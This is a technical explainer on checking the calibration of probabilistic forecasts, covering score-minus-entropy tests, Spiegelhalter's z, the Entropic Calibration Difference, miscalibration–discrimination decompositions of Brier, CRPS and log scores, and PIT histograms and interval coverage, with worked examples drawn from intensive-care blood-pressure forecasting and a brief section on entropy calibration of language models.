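Entropy can't rank forecasts, but it becomes useful when subtracted from NLL. Every other proper score has its own entropy, which is the average score a forecast would receive if it were true. The entropy of the Brier score is p(1 − p) for a stated probability p, and the entropy of CRPS is σ/√π for a normal forecast with standard deviation σ.

The entropy also determines the score. For a yes-or-no outcome y, coded 1 or 0, any proper score with a smooth entropy H has the form

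S(p, y) = H(p) + H′(p)(y − p)

where H′ is the slope of H. This is the height, at the observed outcome, of the straight line that touches the entropy curve at p. For the Brier score, H′(p) = 1 − 2p. If the event happens, the formula gives p(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)(1 − p), which simplifies to (1 − p)², the usual squared error.

Forecasts are auto-calibrated when, among patients who receive the same forecast, outcomes follow that forecast. The average score of those patients then equals the forecast's entropy, apart from chance, so the mean score over all patients should equal the mean entropy. In *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions*, Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle (2022) test calibration by subtracting each forecast's entropy from its score and running a t-test of whether the average difference is zero.

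| Stated standard deviation | NLL minus entropy | CRPS minus its own entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.328 |
| 1 (true) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.375 | −0.473 |

When the forecast mean is right, the sign of the gap shows whether the forecast is too narrow or too wide. A positive gap means the outcomes were more surprising than the forecast implied, so the forecast was overconfident, and a negative gap means it was underconfident.

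Subtracting the entropy also removes the effects of the unit of measurement and the difficulty of the task, which make a mean NLL hard to interpret. Changing the unit shifts the NLL and the entropy equally. An easier task lowers both equally for a calibrated forecaster. *predicating predictivity* (2019) gives the example of weather forecasting, which is easier in Las Vegas than in Boston because predicting no rain in Las Vegas is right about 90% of the time.

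Even when normal forecasts are calibrated, the gap between one patient's NLL and the entropy varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.71 nats. With 100 independent patients, the mean gap has a standard error of 0.07, so a mean gap of −0.375 would be clear evidence of underconfidence, but one of 0.05 could easily arise by chance.

### The Entropic Calibration Difference

Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025) propose NLL minus entropy as a calibration measure, the Entropic Calibration Difference (ECD), in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*. They took the idea from target tracking, where engineers estimate a moving object's position from noisy measurements and check whether the errors are as large as the tracker's stated uncertainty implies.

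For a yes-or-no outcome, the ECD is the average of

(p − y) log(p / (1 − p))

This is the H′(p)(y − p) term from the formula above, where H′ is the slope of the entropy for NLL. Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% risk. The value is −0.277 if the event doesn't happen and 1.109 if it does. If the risk really is 20%, these average to zero, since 0.8 × (−0.277) + 0.2 × 1.109 ≈ 0. A value for one patient therefore doesn't usefully indicate whether the model is overconfident, even though the paper describes individual predictions in those terms.

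The ECD penalises overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence. For a normal forecast, the expected gap can rise without limit as the stated spread shrinks, but it can't fall below −0.5 as the spread grows. Sumler and colleagues see this as an advantage because they consider underconfident models safer. They interpret a score near zero as "safe" rather than perfect calibration.

That reasoning doesn't always hold in medicine, because whether overconfidence or underconfidence does more harm depends on the treatment. If the model for the patient in septic shock gave a standard deviation of 16 mm Hg instead of a correct 8, the predicted risk of a pressure at or below 65 would be 33% instead of 19%. Staff might then give drugs to raise the blood pressure of a patient who didn't need them.

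### A parallel in language models

Researchers make the same comparison for language models, which generate text one word or part of a word at a time. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) defines a model as entropy calibrated if the entropy of the text it generates equals its log loss on text written by people. The researchers tested four families of models, with roughly 0.4 to 72 billion parameters, on encyclopaedia articles, stories and computer code.

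Models trained only to predict text had entropy well above their log loss, and the gap widened as the generated text grew longer. Each generated token is part of the input for the next, so an odd choice makes further odd choices more likely. The gap was hardly smaller for larger models on ordinary text, but it was moderately smaller on code. Further training to follow instructions lowered the entropy but raised the log loss, and it made the entropy of the largest models too low.

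A clinical model that simulates a patient's course hour by hour could fail in the same way, because it also uses its own simulated values as inputs. Its entropy might match its NLL when each forecast starts from real measurements but diverge from it over a simulated day. To detect this, an evaluator would need to compare the two at each forecast horizon.

### Spiegelhalter's test

A widely used test for predicted risks applies the same subtraction to the Brier score. Spiegelhalter (1986), in *Probabilistic prediction in patient management and clinical trials*, introduced it for medical predictions. Each patient contributes (1 − 2p)(y − p), which is the Brier score minus its entropy. The test statistic is

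z = Σ (1 − 2p)(y − p) / √[Σ (1 − 2p)² p(1 − p)]

where the sums run over patients. If the forecasts are calibrated and the patients are independent, z approximately follows a standard normal distribution in a large sample, so a value beyond ±1.96 is evidence of miscalibration at the 5% level.

Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for each of 200 patients, and 32 have the event instead of the expected 20. The numerator is 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 and the denominator is 3.4, so z is 2.8 and the test correctly indicates miscalibration.

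A positive z means that the Brier score is worse than the forecasts implied, which happens when the predicted risks are on balance too close to 0 or 1. For risks below 50%, that means they are too low. In the example just given, z is positive and the predicted risk is 10% instead of 16%. *Using Machine Learning to Evaluate the Value of Genetic Liabilities* (2024), a study that classifies people by whether they have high blood pressure, states that a positive z means the predicted probabilities are too high, which is incorrect for this example.

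Errors can also cancel. Suppose 100 patients receive a stated risk of 10% and 15 have the event, while another 100 receive a stated risk of 30% and 20 have it. The first group contributes 0.8 × 5 = 4 to the numerator and the second contributes 0.4 × (−10) = −4, so z is zero although both risks are wrong. The ECD for the same patients is slightly positive (0.013) because it weights the two errors differently.

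The most serious blind spot is a forecast of 50%. Both entropies peak there, so their slope is zero and the patient contributes nothing to the ECD whether or not the event happens. A model that gave everyone a 50% risk of death would have an ECD of exactly zero even in a unit where 5% of patients die. Spiegelhalter's z would be undefined because its numerator and denominator would both be zero.

### What the gap misses for measured outcomes

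For normal forecasts, NLL minus entropy is half the difference between the mean squared standardised error and 1, so it measures only that mean.

Suppose that every outcome again has a standard deviation of 1, but a model's forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.8 for half the patients and 1.512 for the other half. The squared standardised errors average 1.56 in the first group and 0.44 in the second, so the overall average is 1. The mean NLL and the mean entropy are then both 1.514, so comparing them doesn't reveal that the standard deviations are wrong in both groups. Overall coverage wouldn't reveal it either, because the 90% intervals contain 81% of outcomes in the first group and 99% in the second, which average to 90%.

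In this case, CRPS minus its own entropy averages −0.07, which would suggest slight underconfidence even though half the patients received overconfident forecasts. Other pairs of widths would make the CRPS gap zero but not the NLL gap.

Too wide a forecast can also mask an error in the mean. If a model's forecasts for patients like the one in septic shock were all 8 mm Hg too high, but it stated a standard deviation of 11.3 instead of 8, the mean squared standardised error would still be 1. With the correct standard deviation of 8, the same bias would produce a gap of 0.5 nats. A positive gap can therefore mean that the forecasts are biased rather than too narrow. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen give a related warning that scores can hide the direction of a bias; here, forecasts 8 mm Hg too low would produce the same gap.

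Knüppel and colleagues recommend the t-test on the gap when ease of interpretation matters most. To have the best chance of detecting miscalibration, they prefer a test that compares the whole distribution of the scores, not just their average, with what the forecasts imply. Both tests can use the energy score when a model produces only samples, and can allow for correlation between successive forecasts.

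### Checking whether scores follow the stated spread

Held, Rufibach and Balabdaoui (2010) offer a way to detect the two-width model in *A Score Regression Approach to Assess Calibration of Continuous Probabilistic Predictions*. They test whether patients with wider forecasts have correspondingly worse scores, instead of comparing two averages. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) describes the method and extends it to several forecasters.

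For calibrated normal forecasts, expected CRPS is 0.564 times the stated standard deviation. The evaluator fits a straight line to the patients' CRPS values against the stated standard deviation. The line should have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.564. Scores vary more for patients with wider forecasts, so the fit gives those patients less weight. A chi-squared test then checks the intercept and slope together.

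A second version uses the Dawid-Sebastiani score,

DSS = log σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

which is the NLL of a normal forecast without its constant. Its expected value is ½ + log σ if the stated mean and variance are right, even if the distribution isn't normal. A line fitted against log σ should therefore have an intercept of 0.5 and a slope of 1.

The two-width model fails both versions. Its expected CRPS is 0.571 for patients with a stated standard deviation of 0.8 and 0.593 for those with 1.512, a slope of 0.03 instead of 0.564. The slope for the Dawid-Sebastiani score is 0.12 instead of 1. These nearly flat slopes show that the stated spread gave almost no information about the size of the errors.

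*Calibration tests for count data* (Wei and Held, 2014) developed score-based calibration tests for counts, such as the number of hypotensive episodes in a day. An R package for disease surveillance implements these tests in *Calibration Tests for Poisson or Negative Binomial Predictions*, where users can choose the Dawid-Sebastiani score, NLL or the version of CRPS for counts.

The regression needs at least two different predicted standard deviations, so it can't test a model that gives every patient the same spread. It also assumes independent pairs of forecasts and outcomes, so hourly forecasts for one patient can't be treated as separate cases. Errors can still cancel among patients with the same predicted spread. If a model predicts a standard deviation of 8 mm Hg for everyone in a group, but the true figure is 4 for half of them and 10.6 for the rest, the group's average Dawid-Sebastiani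 score is the same as a calibrated model's would be.

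## Can a forecast score better and be worse calibrated?

A forecast can score better than another and be worse calibrated, because a proper score measures both calibration and how well forecasts distinguish between patients. An improvement in distinguishing between patients can outweigh a large penalty for miscalibration.

Suppose each patient has a known usual level of some laboratory measurement. The levels vary between patients with a standard deviation of 2, and each new reading varies around the patient's own level with a standard deviation of 1. Both are normally distributed, and the readings as a whole have a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24. The table compares three forecasts of the next reading.

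| Forecast | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal forecast, standard deviation 2.24 | 90% | 1.262 |
| Centred on the patient's level, standard deviation 0.5 | 59% | 0.610 |
| Centred on the patient's level, standard deviation 1 (true) | 90% | 0.564 |

The forecast with a standard deviation of 0.5 is half as wide as it should be, yet its CRPS is less than half that of the calibrated marginal forecast. Even a forecast that put all its probability on the patient's usual level would score much better than the marginal forecast, with a CRPS of 0.798.

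### Splitting the score

To see how much of a score comes from miscalibration, an evaluator computes three averages over the same patients:

- S, the mean score of the original forecasts
- S_C, the mean score after recalibration, which replaces each forecast with the distribution of outcomes among the patients who received it
- S_R, the mean score of the marginal forecast

Then

S = (S − S_C) − (S_R − S_C) + S_R

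This is true of any three numbers, because S_C and S_R cancel. The first bracket is the miscalibration component, the part of the score that recalibration would remove. The second is the discrimination component, which measures how much the recalibrated forecasts improve on the marginal forecast. The last term is the uncertainty component, which depends only on the outcomes. Siegert (2017), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, derived the split this way and noted that the same method works for other scores.

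Doubling the too-narrow forecast's standard deviation recalibrates it to the true distribution and lowers the CRPS from 0.610 to 0.564. The original forecast's miscalibration component is therefore 0.610 − 0.564 = 0.046. Its discrimination component is 0.697 and its uncertainty component is 1.262, so miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty equals its CRPS of 0.610, apart from rounding. The marginal forecast has the same uncertainty component, but its miscalibration and discrimination components are both zero.

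With unlimited data, neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative. Because the score is proper, the true distribution of outcomes among patients who share a forecast has the lowest possible expected score. The recalibrated forecast therefore scores at least as well on average as the original forecast or the marginal one. Waghmare and Ziegel write the miscalibration component of any proper score as the average divergence of the forecasts from their recalibrated versions (for NLL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence).

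When two models forecast the same outcomes, the uncertainty component is the same for both, so the worse-calibrated model scores better whenever its advantage in discrimination exceeds its extra miscalibration. In the example, a forecast centred on the patient's level has a lower CRPS than the marginal forecast at any stated standard deviation below 5.06, although it is calibrated only at a standard deviation of 1.

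A worse-calibrated forecast can also have a better NLL, although NLL leaves less room for this than CRPS does. The too-narrow forecast has a miscalibration component of 0.807 nats and a discrimination component of 0.805, which nearly cancel, so its NLL of 2.226 is almost the same as the marginal forecast's 2.224. With a stated standard deviation of 0.6 instead of 0.5, its NLL would fall to 1.797, well below the marginal forecast's, but its 90% intervals would still contain only 68% of outcomes.

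The split also shows which faults a developer can repair. Doubling the standard deviation would fix the too-narrow forecast completely. No adjustment could make the marginal forecast distinguish between patients, because it contains no information about individuals. The too-narrow model is the better starting point, but its intervals need recalibrating before a hospital uses them.

### Real forecasts

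Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, found the same pattern in finance. They evaluated daily forecasts from 2008 to 2022 of the level that a stock-index future's return should fall below on only 1% of days. One method used the 1% quantile of returns over the previous 250 trading days, which makes it close to a marginal forecast. A second method used price movements within each day.

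| Method | Mean quantile score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movements within the day | 4.018 | 0.270 | 1.831 |
| Previous 250 days | 5.114 | 0.077 | 0.543 |

The method with the better score had more than three times the miscalibration of the simpler method. A calibration test rejected the better-scoring method (p = 0.003) but not the simpler one (p = 0.32). Dimitriadis and Puke warn that bank regulators who rely on such tests may reject the best forecasts and accept ones that react slowly to a crisis.

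The opposite mistake is to improve calibration at the expense of accuracy and the overall score. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, re-examined histogram binning, which an earlier study had ranked best on calibration error alone. This method divides the stated probabilities into intervals and replaces each probability with the observed frequency in its interval. Resin applied it to seven image classifiers. On a dataset with ten categories, binning reduced the average miscalibration component of the Brier score from 0.0006 to 0.0001, but the Brier score rose from 0.008 to 0.018 and accuracy fell from 95% to 89%. On a dataset with 100 categories, accuracy fell from 78% to 48%.

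Binning reduced discrimination because it gave the same probability to many images that the original classifiers distinguished. A smoothed form of isotonic regression reduced miscalibration less than binning but kept all the discrimination, so it had the best Brier score on both of the study's datasets.

### Estimating the split for yes-or-no outcomes

Evaluators don't know the true distribution of outcomes for each forecast, so they have to estimate the recalibrated forecasts from data. Allan Murphy's method of 1973 does this for the Brier score by grouping patients with the same stated risk. If n_k of the n patients receive a stated risk p_k, a share f_k of them have the event, and the overall share is r, then

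Brier score = Σ (n_k/n)(p_k − f_k)² − Σ (n_k/n)(f_k − r)² + r(1 − r)

Spiegelhalter's test missed the errors in an earlier example, where 15 of 100 patients with a stated risk of 10% had the event, as did 20 of 100 with a stated risk of 30%. Murphy's formula detects them because it squares the error in each group. The miscalibration component is 0.0063, the discrimination component is 0.0006 and the uncertainty component is 0.1444. The Brier score is 0.150, slightly worse than the 0.1444 from giving all 200 patients a risk of 17.5%.

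Murphy's method fails when every patient has a different stated risk, as with most modern models. Each group then contains one patient and has an observed frequency of 0 or 1, so the "recalibrated" forecasts are perfect and the miscalibration component equals the whole Brier score. Evaluators usually respond by grouping similar risks into bins, but the result then depends on the choice of bins. Errors can cancel and go undetected if the bins are wide, while chance variation is counted as miscalibration if they are narrow.

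Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid this choice with isotonic regression, which assumes that actual risk never falls as stated risk rises. The method sorts patients by stated risk. Wherever the observed frequency falls from one patient or group to the next, it merges the two and averages their outcomes, repeating until no falls remain.

For example, suppose five patients have stated risks of 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and only the second and fifth have the event. The method merges the middle three patients, so the recalibrated risks are 0%, 33%, 33%, 33% and 100%.

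The assumption is reasonable for most models, but it changes the result for a model that ranks patients wrongly. The earlier model swapped the risks of two equal-sized groups, giving 90% to patients with a true risk of 10% and 10% to patients with a true risk of 90%. Its expected Brier score is 0.73. Murphy's method gives a miscalibration of 0.64 and a discrimination of 0.16, because the forecasts separate the groups. Isotonic regression can't reverse the order, so it assigns everyone 50%, which gives a miscalibration of 0.48 and a discrimination of 0.

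### Estimating the split for the CRPS

For measured outcomes, Candille and Talagrand's 2005 method follows Murphy's most closely. It groups patients who received the same predictive distribution. This is the ideal definition in theory, but two patients rarely receive identical distributions. When every distribution is unique, each recalibrated forecast puts all its probability on that patient's own outcome, so the whole CRPS counts as miscalibration.

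Hersbach's 2000 method works for forecasts that consist of a fixed number of simulated values. If a model produces 50 values for each patient, the forecast gives a 20% probability that the outcome falls below the gap between the 10th and 11th smallest values. The method compares this probability with how often outcomes fall below that gap, squares the difference, and weights it by the gap's average width. It repeats this for the other gaps and adds up the results.

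Because this comparison pools all the patients, opposite errors can cancel. Arnold and colleagues describe a case in which half the forecasts spread their probability evenly from −1 to 0 and the other half from 0 to 1, but the outcomes are concentrated towards −1 in the first group and towards 1 in the second. Recalibration would remove a fifth of the CRPS, yet Hersbach's miscalibration component, in the slightly modified form they use, is zero. Hersbach also defined discrimination as the remainder, so it can be negative, which makes no sense for a measure of information.

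Another approach starts from the threshold or quantile form of the CRPS and applies isotonic regression to each threshold or quantile separately. The components are never negative, but the separate corrections may be inconsistent. For example, a patient's recalibrated chance of a pressure below 70 mm Hg could be lower than the chance of one below 65.

Arnold and colleagues recalibrate whole distributions instead. They rank one forecast above another if, for every possible value, it gives an equal or higher probability of exceeding that value. They then give the patients new distributions that preserve this ranking, choosing the set with the lowest mean CRPS. The original forecasts and the marginal forecast both preserve the ranking, so neither can score better than the chosen set. Miscalibration and discrimination therefore cannot be negative.

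The method can miss miscalibration if outcomes don't follow the ranking. In one of the paper's examples, with three possible forecasts, it estimates the miscalibration component as 0.003 when the true value is 0.018. Many forecasts also can't be ranked, because the CDFs of two normal distributions with different standard deviations always cross. For example, a forecast of 72 mm Hg with a standard deviation of 8 and one of 80 with a standard deviation of 10 have the same CDF value at 40 mm Hg, and their order reverses below that.

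Arnold and colleagues therefore ignore differences far outside the range of observed outcomes, as long as this changes the mean CRPS by less than a thousandth. This solves the problem if no patient's pressure was near 40 mm Hg, but it doesn't help with forecasts of 72 and 73 mm Hg with the same two standard deviations, because those cross at 68. When fewer pairs of forecasts can be ranked, the method can fit each patient's own outcome more closely, so the estimated miscalibration rises.

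The choice of method makes a large difference in practice. The table shows Arnold and colleagues' results for a 52-member forecast of next-day rainfall at Frankfurt Airport and for forecasts made with EasyUQ on two machine-learning datasets.

| | Frankfurt rainfall | Boston house prices | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CRPS | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.35 |
| Uncertainty | 1.21 | 4.76 | 0.43 |
| Miscalibration: Candille and Talagrand | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.35 |
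| Miscalibration: isotonic, whole distributions | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Miscalibration: isotonic, each quantile | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| Miscalibration: isotonic, each threshold | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Miscalibration: Hersbach, modified | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.08 |

Estimates of the rainfall forecast's miscalibration component range from 0.08 to 0.75, so a reported value means little unless the paper names the estimation method. Recalibration would remove 45% of the forecast's CRPS according to the isotonic method for whole distributions, yet the forecast still comfortably beats the marginal forecast.

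The two machine-learning datasets come from a larger study that used eight datasets to compare seven ways to turn a neural network's single prediction into a distribution. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off, discriminated well but was poorly calibrated. A method based on the Laplace approximation was better calibrated but discriminated less well. EasyUQ and conformal prediction, which learn from the network's past predictions and outcomes, were generally well calibrated and often had the best CRPS. A normal distribution with the same width for every case also did surprisingly well.

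EasyUQ's results show that a component of the CRPS is hard to interpret on its own. Its discrimination component was 3.81 on the Boston data and 0.15 on the wine data. Arnold and colleagues describe its miscalibration as low compared with that of its rivals, but on the Boston data it was still 46% of the CRPS. The Boston dataset has only 506 cases, so overfitting by the recalibration probably accounts for part of that figure.

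### The log score and infinite miscalibration

For yes-or-no outcomes, isotonic regression can split the log score (NLL) into components, as it does the Brier score. Dimitriadis and colleagues split both scores for the solar-flare forecasts described earlier. The uncertainty component is 0.211 for the Brier score and 0.614 for the log score.

| Source of forecasts | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Log score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
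|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.449 | 0.027 | 0.191 |
| Royal Observatory of Belgium | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.515 | 0.036 | 0.135 |
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 | ∞ | ∞ | 0.085 |
| Trinity College Dublin | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.587 | 0.101 | 0.128 |

The Korean forecasts had half the miscalibration of the Belgian ones as measured by the Brier score, but their overall Brier score was worse because they discriminated less. Their miscalibration was infinite under the log score because some forecasts of 0% or 100% were wrong. Recalibration replaced those forecasts with observed frequencies, so the discrimination component stayed finite.

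An infinite component doesn't show how well the other probabilities matched the outcomes. An evaluator who gets one should report how many forecasts caused it and also give the Brier components.

For measured outcomes, the isotonic method can't split NLL because it produces distributions made of separate points, which have no density to score. Arnold and colleagues know of no replacement with the same guarantees. An evaluator can instead fit a simple correction, such as one that shifts every forecast mean and multiplies every standard deviation by a constant, and report how far it lowers NLL on separate data. In the laboratory example, that correction would recover all 0.807 nats. In general, it reveals only the miscalibration that a shift and a rescaling can fix.

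The score for a model that reports only prediction intervals can be split in a similar way. *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (2025) splits the interval score, which penalises wide intervals and outcomes that fall outside them.

### How many patients the estimates need

Miscalibration and discrimination both tend to look too large in small samples, because the evaluator fits the recalibration to the same outcomes used to score it. With Murphy's method, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected miscalibration component equal to the sum of p_k(1 − p_k) over the groups, divided by the number of patients. With ten groups and risks near 20%, that is 0.008 for 200 patients and 0.0008 for 2,000. The value for 200 patients is larger than the 0.0063 in the two-group example, where the stated risks were wrong by 5 and 10 percentage points.

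Isotonic regression also fits noise. Suppose 200 patients all have a 20% risk, and a model assigns each a different risk at random. The estimated discrimination component still averages about 0.004, because the method fits upward steps that occur by chance. With 2,000 patients, the average is 0.0006.

An evaluator can estimate the excess miscalibration by drawing many sets of artificial outcomes from the forecasts and repeating the split for each set. The forecasts are calibrated for these outcomes by construction, so any miscalibration component comes from chance. If the component for the real outcomes is no larger than most of those for the artificial outcomes, the data give no clear evidence of miscalibration. When several forecasts concern the same patient, the artificial outcomes must also be realistically correlated, or the chance component will look too small.

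Dimitriadis and Puke prefer to recalibrate with a straight line, which overfits less than isotonic regression. Their method applies to forecasts of a mean or a quantile and tests whether two forecasters differ in miscalibration or discrimination. In a comparison of inflation forecasts using this method, professional forecasters discriminated significantly better than consumers, even though the two groups' overall scores didn't differ significantly. However, a straight line can't detect nonlinear errors, such as stated risks that are too low in the middle of the range and too high at both ends.

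*Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) uses the isotonic split only to describe results, keeps the Brier score on new data as its main measure, and compares components only within one dataset. Restricting comparisons to one dataset matters in medicine because patient populations differ. If the usual levels in the laboratory example had a standard deviation of 4 instead of 2, the too-narrow model's discrimination component would rise from 0.697 to 1.762, even though its forecasts would be no better for any individual patient.

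### When a small component matters

The too-narrow forecast's miscalibration component is only 7.5% of its CRPS, but the error can still matter clinically. Suppose a reading is dangerous if it is at least 2 units above the patient's usual level. The true risk of such a reading is 1 in 44, but the forecast probability is about 1 in 32,000. A clinician who relied on the forecast would see no reason to monitor the patient.

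The miscalibration component of a score is an average over patients, and it weights errors by their size, not by their consequences. Suppose doctors treat anyone with a risk of at least 10%. In a population of 10,000, a model gives 1,000 patients a risk of 4% when their true risk is 12%. This adds only 0.0006 to the miscalibration component of the Brier score, but all 1,000 go untreated and about 120 of them have the event. If the model instead gave those patients a risk of 95% when their true risk was 70%, it would add about ten times as much to the component without changing any treatment decision.

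Splitting a score that depends on one decision threshold reveals such errors. Dimitriadis and colleagues did this for a threshold of 50%, where the score is the misclassification rate. Recalibrating the Belgian flare forecasts would lower their Brier score by only 0.014, but their misclassification rate from 26.3% to 22.5%. A hospital would use its own treatment threshold instead.

For measured outcomes, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) splits scores that emphasise extreme values, so the miscalibration component describes only the relevant tail. Arnold and colleagues' isotonic method also works with the threshold-weighted CRPS, so an evaluator could use it to examine forecasts of dangerously low blood pressure. Like the weighted score, the miscalibration component may barely change when forecasts of rare events are wrong. The number of patients who had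 low pressure also limits what the split can detect, even in a large dataset.

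## How is calibration checked directly for a measured quantity?

The most common direct check uses the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the forecast CDF evaluated at the observed value. For the patient in septic shock, the PIT is 0.03 if the outcome is 57 mm Hg, 0.19 if it is 65, and 0.50 if it is 72.

The PIT is below 0.1 exactly when the outcome falls below the forecast's 10% quantile. If continuous forecasts are calibrated, this happens for 10% of patients. The same reasoning applies at every other level, so the PIT values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An evaluator can sort the values into ten bins of equal width and look for bins that hold much more or less than 10% of patients.

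### Shapes of the PIT histogram

Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen illustrated the common shapes with 100,000 simulated outcomes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table gives the expected share of outcomes in three of the ten bins for three of their wrong forecasts.

| Forecast | Lowest bin | Bin from 0.4 to 0.5 | Highest bin | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of 0.75 | 17% | 8% | 17% | U |
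| Standard deviation of 2 | 0.5% | 19% | 0.5% | Hump |
| Mean of 0.5 | 22% | 9% | 4% | Downward slope |

A U-shaped probability integral transform (PIT) histogram suggests that the forecasts are too narrow, because too many outcomes land in their tails. A hump suggests they are too wide. A downward slope means outcomes tend to be lower than forecast, and an upward slope means they tend to be higher.

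A U shape can also come from opposite biases. Suppose a model's forecasts have the correct standard deviation of 8 mm Hg, but their means are 8 mm Hg too high for half the patients and 8 mm Hg too low for the rest. Each end bin then holds 20% of outcomes. Widening the forecasts would flatten the histogram, but correcting the two biases would do so without making the forecasts less sharp.

Small samples produce uneven histograms by chance. With 200 patients, each bin should hold about 20, but counts from 12 to 28 are unremarkable.

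### A single number for PIT calibration

Researchers often summarise the PIT values with a probabilistic calibration error:

PCE = (1/M) Σ |Ĥ(αⱼ) − αⱼ|

Here Ĥ(αⱼ) is the share of patients whose PIT is at or below αⱼ, and α₁, …, α_M are evenly spaced levels, such as 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9. *Reliability-Centered Evaluation of Sparse Longitudinal CT Lesion-Size Forecasting with Conformal Interval Calibration* (2026) used this error, with 19 levels from 0.05 to 0.95, to check forecasts of lesion size on CT scans.

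Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, suggest as a loose guide that models with errors below 0.05 are much better calibrated than models with errors above 0.15. But a model with a small error can still be badly calibrated in the tails. A normal forecast whose standard deviation is 25% too small has an error of only 0.045 when calculated over nine levels, yet its 90% intervals contain 78% of outcomes. *Causal Longitudinal Prior-Fitted Networks for Counterfactual Outcome Prediction* (2026) similarly reports a PIT-based error of 0.029 and 78% coverage at the 90% level for its cancer task.

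Chance also adds to the error. With nine levels, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected error of 0.048 when tested on 50 patients, 0.024 on 200 and 0.008 on 2,000. Dheur and Ben Taieb therefore plotted each network's error beside that of a simulated, perfectly calibrated model.

### Coverage and interval width

Coverage is easier for clinicians to interpret. The evaluator counts how many outcomes fall inside the 50%, 80%, 90% and 95% prediction intervals. The evaluator also reports the average width of each interval, because the marginal forecast, which gives every patient the same distribution, has correct coverage too.

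Checking interval coverage at one level is not enough to establish calibration. *Non-invasive Blood Glucose Estimation from Wearable Physiological Signals* (2026) rescaled its predicted variances, after which its 95% intervals contained 94.4% of glucose values, but its intervals at lower levels still contained more values than their nominal percentages. If the predicted distribution has the wrong shape, rescaling can correct coverage at one level without correcting it at others.

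The two ends of an interval also need separate checks. Suppose 8% of blood pressures fall below a model's 5% quantile and 2% fall above its 95% quantile. The 90% interval contains 90% of the pressures, as it should, but low pressures are more common than the model predicts. *t₀* (2026), which presents a general forecasting model, therefore reports coverage for each quantile as well as for each interval.

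### Counts, rounded values and simulated forecasts

The PIT needs an adjustment when single values have a positive probability. Suppose a model predicts each patient's daily number of hypotensive episodes with a Poisson distribution whose mean is 0.5. The probability of no episodes is 0.61 and of at most one is 0.91, so the CDF at the observed count is either 0.61 or at least 0.91. Eight of the ten bins would be empty even if the forecast were perfect.

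The randomised PIT solves this by drawing a value at random from the step that the CDF takes at the outcome:

Z = F(y−) + U × (F(y) − F(y−))

F(y−) is the forecast probability of a value strictly below y, and U is a random number between 0 and 1. If a Poisson forecast has a mean of 4 and six episodes occur, the probability of five or fewer is 0.785 and the probability of six or fewer is 0.889, so Z is a random number between those two. The evaluator can instead spread the patient's contribution evenly over this interval so that the histogram doesn't change with each run.

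Rounded measurements work the same way. If staff round pressures to the nearest 5 mm Hg, a charted 65 means a pressure between 62.5 and 67.5. For the patient in septic shock, the forecast CDF is 0.12 at the lower limit and 0.29 at the upper, so the PIT is a random number between those two values.

Coverage has the same problem. If a forecast correctly gives a tumour a 30% chance of vanishing, its 10% quantile is a size of zero. But 30% of such tumours will have a size at or below that quantile, not 10%, so a perfect forecast appears to be off by 20 percentage points.

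Another method for counts, the double PIT, leaves F(y) unadjusted and compares its distribution with the one it would have if outcomes followed the forecasts. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) shows that a forecast of a discrete outcome can pass this check and fail the randomised PIT, or the reverse.

If a model produces only simulated values, the evaluator can rank the observed value among them. With ten simulated pressures there are eleven possible ranks, and all should be equally common. The range from the lowest to the highest of the ten should therefore contain 9/11, or about 82%, of outcomes.

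Ranks can also test whole trajectories. The evaluator reduces each trajectory to one number, such as its lowest pressure, and ranks the observed trajectory among the simulated ones. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen simulated forecasts that were correct at every time point but had the wrong correlation between time points. Checks at one time point could not detect the wrong correlation, but all four trajectory rankings they tried did.

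### Errors that cancel between patients

A flat PIT histogram does not show that the forecasts are right for any particular group of patients. Suppose a unit has equal numbers of stable and unstable patients:

- For each stable patient, the model spreads its probability evenly from 60 to 100 mm Hg. The outcomes actually spread evenly from 70 to 90.
- For each unstable patient, it spreads its probability evenly from 50 to 90 mm Hg. Half the outcomes actually spread evenly from 50 to 60, and the other half from 80 to 90.

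| | 100 stable patients | 100 unstable patients | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIT from 0 to 0.25 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| PIT from 0.25 to 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| PIT from 0.5 to 0.75 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| PIT from 0.75 to 1 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Coverage of 50% intervals | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 100% | 80% | 90% |

The overall histogram is flat and overall coverage is correct at every level. But for unstable patients, the model predicts a 25% chance of a pressure below 60 mm Hg, and 50% of them have a pressure that low.

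Statisticians have defined a series of stricter requirements that rule out more of this cancellation:

| Form of calibration | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Marginal | The average forecast probability of being at or below any value equals the overall frequency |
| Probabilistic | The PIT values of all patients together are uniform |
| Threshold | Among patients given the same probability of being at or below a value, that share of outcomes is at or below it |
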